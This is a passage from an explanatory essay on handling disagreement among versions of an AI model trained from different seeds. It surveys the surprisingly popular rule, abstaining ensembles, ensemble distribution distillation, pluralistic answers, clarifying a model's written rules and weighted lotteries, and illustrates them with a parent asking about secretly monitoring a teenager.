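In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. The researchers also asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that shared knowledge many times. The rule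 in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The rule has worked less well with language models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five open models for answers and for predictions of how the vote would split. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor any of four other ways of combining answers consistently beat a single answer. Choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, but no better than guessing on the other tests. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at telling what was true. The rule needs a minority that knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake, but such minorities were rare.

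Ai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimate each model's expectations from how often the models' past answers match. They prove that if the models do at least as well as guessing and err independently, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. In a simulation with four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-option questions, the majority answer was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular answer 79.9%.

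They also looked at 13,886 real exam questions on which at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong answer. The majority was right on only 17% of these. Giving more weight to models whose patterns of agreement suggested they were more accurate raised that to 25%. Such weighting would help little with versions of one model, which are about equally accurate by definition.

The rule's main condition looks hard to meet for versions that differ only in seed. A version that recognised the quotation in the news article would also have to predict that most other versions would miss it, and its training gives it no information about what they missed. The rule seems better suited to the human annotators who supply the training labels. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a greeting between two gay friends insulting and expect 90% of annotators to agree. The other three call it friendly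 but expect 80% to call it insulting, because they know how outsiders hear the word. On average, the annotators expect 87% to choose "insulting", but only 70% do, so "friendly" is the surprisingly popular label.

The rule can also fail in moral and political disputes, because people may know they are outnumbered without being better informed. Suppose 20% of annotators think that mocking a religion should count as hate speech and correctly expect 20% to say so, while everyone else expects 10%. The average expectation is 12%, below the actual 20%, so the minority's view is surprisingly popular. This shows only that the majority underestimated how many people disagreed with it. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that researchers have usually applied the rule to factual judgments, where they could look up the answer afterwards.

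## What can be done with disagreement besides averaging it away?

A consensus target turns a divided vote into one answer, and users who get that answer can't tell whether the versions were unanimous or split six to five. Halpern and colleagues kept several reward models, which left the division visible. When the versions split, a developer can also hand the case to a person, tell the user that the question is open, repair the rule the versions learned, or let a lottery decide.

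### Leaving the case to someone else

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, let an ensemble answer only when a statistical test supports its majority. They train *n* versions with different seeds and count the votes for the two most popular answers. Then they calculate how likely so lopsided a vote would be if versions in general were evenly split. With two possible answers and *a* votes for the winner, the chance is

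$$P=\frac{2}{2^{n}}\sum_{k=a}^{n}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ensemble answers if *P* is no higher than a chosen limit α, and otherwise it abstains. With eleven versions and α at 0.05, a 10–1 vote passes (*P* is 0.012) but a 9–2 vote doesn't (0.065). An ensemble of five would never answer, because even a 5–0 vote gives a *P* of 0.0625. On any input, the chance that the ensemble gives an answer other than the most common one among all possible versions is at most α, though the most common answer may still be wrong.

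Black and colleagues tried this on seven datasets, from credit records to pictures of clothing. Among 24 ensembles of ten versions each, no two gave conflicting answers on any test case. The ensembles abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six of the datasets, and on 29.1% in the smallest, which had 800 examples. With twenty versions per ensemble, abstention fell to between 1.4% and 3.6% in the six datasets and to 16.5% in the smallest.

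The rates fall because more votes let the test detect a smaller majority. With 1,000 versions, even a 540–460 split passes, although deploying one of those versions would be little better than tossing a coin. Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), therefore look at the size of the majority. Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two randomly chosen versions agree. If $B_0$ of *B* versions give one answer and $B_1$ give the other, it is

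$$1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

For the 540–460 split this is about 0.50, and more versions wouldn't raise it. In the experiments the ensemble abstains below 0.75, so with many versions it needs a majority of about 85% to give an answer.

Cooper and colleagues trained each version on its own bootstrap sample, so disagreements between versions also reflect differences in the data. On one set of census records, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The abstaining ensemble was wrong on 8% of the cases it answered, and the error rate on the cases it skipped was close to 40%. But it skipped 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Averaging groups of models before counting votes cut those rates to 5.4% and 2.0%, but raised the error on answered cases to 14%. Averaging first is a poor choice for disputed questions, because it hides much of the disagreement that the abstention rule is meant to detect.

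In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler rule on medical images, under which an ensemble of five versions answers only if all five agree. They trained 50 versions of each of four networks on five kinds of image, changing only the seed that sets the final layer's starting weights. On blood cells, two single versions of one network agreed on 99.6% of images. Two ensembles agreed on every image that both answered, and each abstained on about 1%. On breast ultrasound, single versions of another network agreed on only 88.5% of images. The ensembles again never conflicted, but they abstained on 28.7%. Lockfisch and colleagues would leave those cases to clinicians.

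Those figures cover only images that both ensembles answered. Two ensembles can abstain on different patients, so the seed can still determine whether a patient gets a diagnosis from software or from a doctor. Unanimous versions can also all be wrong. The least accurate ultrasound versions agreed unusually often because they got the same images wrong. The rule also becomes stricter with every version added, and the full set of 50 ultrasound versions disagreed on 48% of images.

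*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes returning a written answer only if enough different models could plausibly have produced it, and abstaining otherwise. This may discard a uniquely good answer.

Abstaining helps only if somebody else then decides. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out that a lender who abstains on an application has in effect denied it. Likewise, a chatbot that abstains has refused, which is what some of the alternative versions would have done. A moderation system that abstains leaves the post up until a moderator reaches it.

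Meyer and colleagues also asked members of the public what should happen when two equally good AI systems disagree about a person. Respondents preferred to let a human expert decide. They strongly opposed using the original model, and they liked a random choice least. Human experts also disagree with each other, so the outcome may depend on who reviews the case. But a reviewer can look up the context and give reasons, and the person affected can respond to those reasons.

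In the earlier example of the hard tenth, with independent errors, eleven versions that answer only when at least ten agree would pass 340 of every 1,000 inputs to reviewers. These include 68 of the 100 hard inputs, on which reviewers could side with a correct minority. On the other 32 hard inputs, ten or eleven versions are wrong, so the system answers wrongly. The remaining 272 referrals are easy inputs that a plain vote would almost always have got right. Reviewers who see mostly such cases may start approving the majority's verdict out of habit, so the developer should show them the dissenting verdict too.

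### Teaching one model how far the versions differ

Distilling an abstaining ensemble into one model would avoid having to run every version, but an ordinary student learns only the average. Suppose seven versions give "permit" a probability of 0.95 and four give it 0.05. The average is 0.62, which the student would also learn if all eleven versions gave exactly 0.62.

The two situations call for different responses. If every version says 0.62, they have probably all learned that annotators are divided, and someone has to decide whose view counts. If the versions are confident in opposite directions, the seed is deciding. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two with entropy, *H*:

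$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k H(p_i)}_{\text{disagreement between versions}}$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the average, and the second is the average uncertainty of the versions. In bits, the confident split gives 0.96 − 0.29 = 0.67, while eleven versions all at 0.62 give zero.

To teach a student this difference, Malinin and colleagues store every version's probabilities for each training input, not just their average as in ordinary distillation. The student outputs a positive number for each possible answer, and together these numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over the probabilities a version might give. The average depends on the numbers' proportions, and for a given average, a larger total means less spread. For example, if there are two possible answers, outputs of 6.2 and 3.8 mean that the versions give the first answer an average probability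 of 0.62 and typically differ from that average by about 0.15. Outputs of 62 and 38 keep the same average but reduce the typical difference to about 0.05. Training adjusts the student to make the versions' stored probabilities as likely as possible under this distribution.

Learning the spread had little effect on accuracy. With an ensemble of 100 networks on CIFAR-100, single networks got 30.4% of pictures wrong, the ensemble 26.3%, an ordinary student 28.0% and the student that learned the spread 27.9%. On the easier CIFAR-10, this student did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 7.3% wrong against 6.7%. The spread also helped distinguish unfamiliar pictures from ones like the CIFAR-100 training data. In pairs with one of each, the unfamiliar picture could be identified from the new student's spread about 84% of the time, compared with 74% from the ordinary student's uncertainty and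 88% from the full ensemble's disagreement.

But a Dirichlet distribution can misrepresent versions that split into two groups. If seven versions assign a probability of 0.7 and four assign 0.3, a Dirichlet with the same average and spread has a single peak near 0.58, a probability that no version gave. Malinin and colleagues suggest mixing several Dirichlets. As in ordinary distillation, the student also benefits from inputs outside the training data, where the versions diverge more. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) extends the method to problems with many possible answers. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so teaching it the spread of a final verdict would probably be easier than teaching it the spread of every token.

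The spread preserves a minority judgment only as a number, but a language model could also describe the disagreement in words. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for giving all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. To train this, a developer could collect the versions' answers to disputed questions, have reviewers drop any position that nobody can defend, and fine-tune the model on replies that present the remaining positions and the reasons for each.

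The reviewers matter because a split between versions doesn't show that both sides are reasonable. Four versions may refuse a request only because it contains an alarming word. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes two measures of success. *Coverage* is the share of the views people actually hold that an answer includes, and *validity* is the share of the answer's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views on eating meat, and an answer gives three of them plus three invented ones, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. A model could raise its coverage just by listing more views, so a developer needs both measures.

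*SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether such a summary is faithful. It hides a word in a fresh answer, then has a language model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading a set of sampled answers. If the summary captures what the samples contain, the two sets of guesses match. The paper sampled answers from one model, but the same test could use answers from several versions.

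Presenting both sides suits questions of opinion, but it makes replies longer and can't settle a case where the system has to act. A platform can't both remove a post and leave it up, and a chatbot that explains why some versions would withhold dangerous instructions still has to decide whether to include them.

### Repairing the rule

Versions may also disagree because nobody has decided what the rule means. He and colleagues, who used disagreement between judge models to find ambiguous rules, trace part of the problem to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. For each revision, the method draws a principle at random from a written list, and the model applies it according to an unstated reading. If the principle is to minimise harm, the model may count only physical injury as harm in one case and include hurt feelings in the next.

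Legal systems have the same problem but more ways of handling it. He et al. describe how agencies turn vague laws into detailed regulations, how precedent ties later judgments to earlier ones, and how courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. Under one canon, if a legislature adopts two contradictory provisions together, neither takes effect. Constitutions for AI models could include the same rule. When about 1,000 Americans helped draft one, their proposals included both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

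When versions trained from different seeds disagree, the rule may have a gap, or the versions may have seen too few examples. A developer can check by asking several people to apply the rule to the disputed cases. If they agree, the versions need more training data. If they disagree and can explain why, the rule has a gap. Someone with the authority to change the rule can then fill the gap, have annotators relabel the affected examples, and retrain.

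This is the only remedy that can turn a minority judgment into the general rule. For example, nine of the eleven versions removed the news article that quotes a slur. A policy team that looks into the two dissents might add a line saying that reporting an attack doesn't count as making one. Later versions would then leave such articles up because of a decision that someone made and can defend.

Making rules more precise takes staff time, new labels and another round of training, and it gives up some flexibility. He and colleagues note that lawmakers sometimes choose vague words on purpose, because people who disagree can then support the same law and because nobody can foresee every case. A precise rule can consistently give bad verdicts on cases its drafters never imagined. But He and colleagues think vagueness is riskier for AI than for law, because AI training has nothing like courts of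 appeal to correct a bad reading.

### Holding a lottery

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries as a fair way to allocate things when more people deserve them than can have them. They build on the philosopher John Broome's account of claims. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney because of a difference of two percentage points. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims respects both claims by giving each patient a chance.

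The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. For example, a patient who would lose only a finger without a medicine might win it over one who would die. In response, Jain and colleagues propose giving the strongest claimants what they need and drawing lots only among borderline cases.

Disagreement between retrained models can show which cases are borderline. Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records to train 11 models, each on a different sample, to predict who would stay out of work for at least a year. There were places on a support programme for a quarter of the people. Anyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place. Anyone whom only some of the models ranked there entered a lottery for the remaining places, weighted by how many models had done so. Someone ranked there by four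 models therefore had a real chance of a place, but would have had none under a majority vote. When the models were random forests, the lottery distributed 32% of the places among 15% of the people. The share of all places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

The argument fits moral advice poorly because advice isn't scarce. A person who asks whether to report a friend's tax fraud isn't competing with other users for the answer, so there are no rival claims to respect by holding a lottery. Jain and colleagues themselves exclude criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant without comparing them with others. Someone seeking advice also wants reasons, and a random draw provides none. The chance that it picks a minority judgment depends on that judgment's share of the votes, not on whether it is wise.

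A lottery does suit the allocation of reviewers' limited time. If the versions refer 340 disputed posts and the reviewers can read only 100, choosing those 100 by lottery gives every post some chance of being reviewed.

### One request and eleven versions

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to read a 15-year-old's messages without the child knowing, and seven of eleven versions would help while four would decline. The table shows how each option would handle this request.

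| Option | What the parent gets | What it costs | What becomes of the four versions' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Help | Training the versions and a student | It disappears |
| Abstaining | A person's decision, or in effect a refusal if nobody is available | Eleven models per request and a reviewer's time | A reviewer can weigh it, or it wins by default |
| Learning the spread | Help, while the developer sees that the versions split | Storing every version's output | It survives as a number, without its reasons |
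| Stating the division | Both positions and the reasons for them | A longer reply, and work to check the reasons | The parent can consider it and reject it |
| Rewriting the rule | Whatever the new rule says | A policy decision, new labels and retraining | It can become the rule or lose for a stated reason |
| Lottery | Help 64% of the time | Different answers to identical requests | It decides 36% of the replies |

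All three abstention rules would abstain on this request. Black and colleagues' test gives a *P* of 0.55, the self-consistency is 0.49, and the versions aren't unanimous. If the developer trained more versions and the proportions stayed the same, the test would eventually allow an answer, such as with a 42–24 split among 66 versions, but the other two rules would still abstain.

The lottery has the same weakness as sampling from the consensus. A parent who asks three times has a 95% chance of getting help at least once.

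The developer can rewrite the rule the versions learned. Suppose it forbids helping anyone to read another person's private messages without consent, and doesn't mention parents. After consulting parents, teenagers and child-protection workers, the developer might decide that the chatbot should suggest monitoring the child knows about, and help with secret monitoring only when there are signs of serious danger. This would combine parts of both groups' answers. The developer could then relabel the examples, train eleven new versions and see whether they still disagree.
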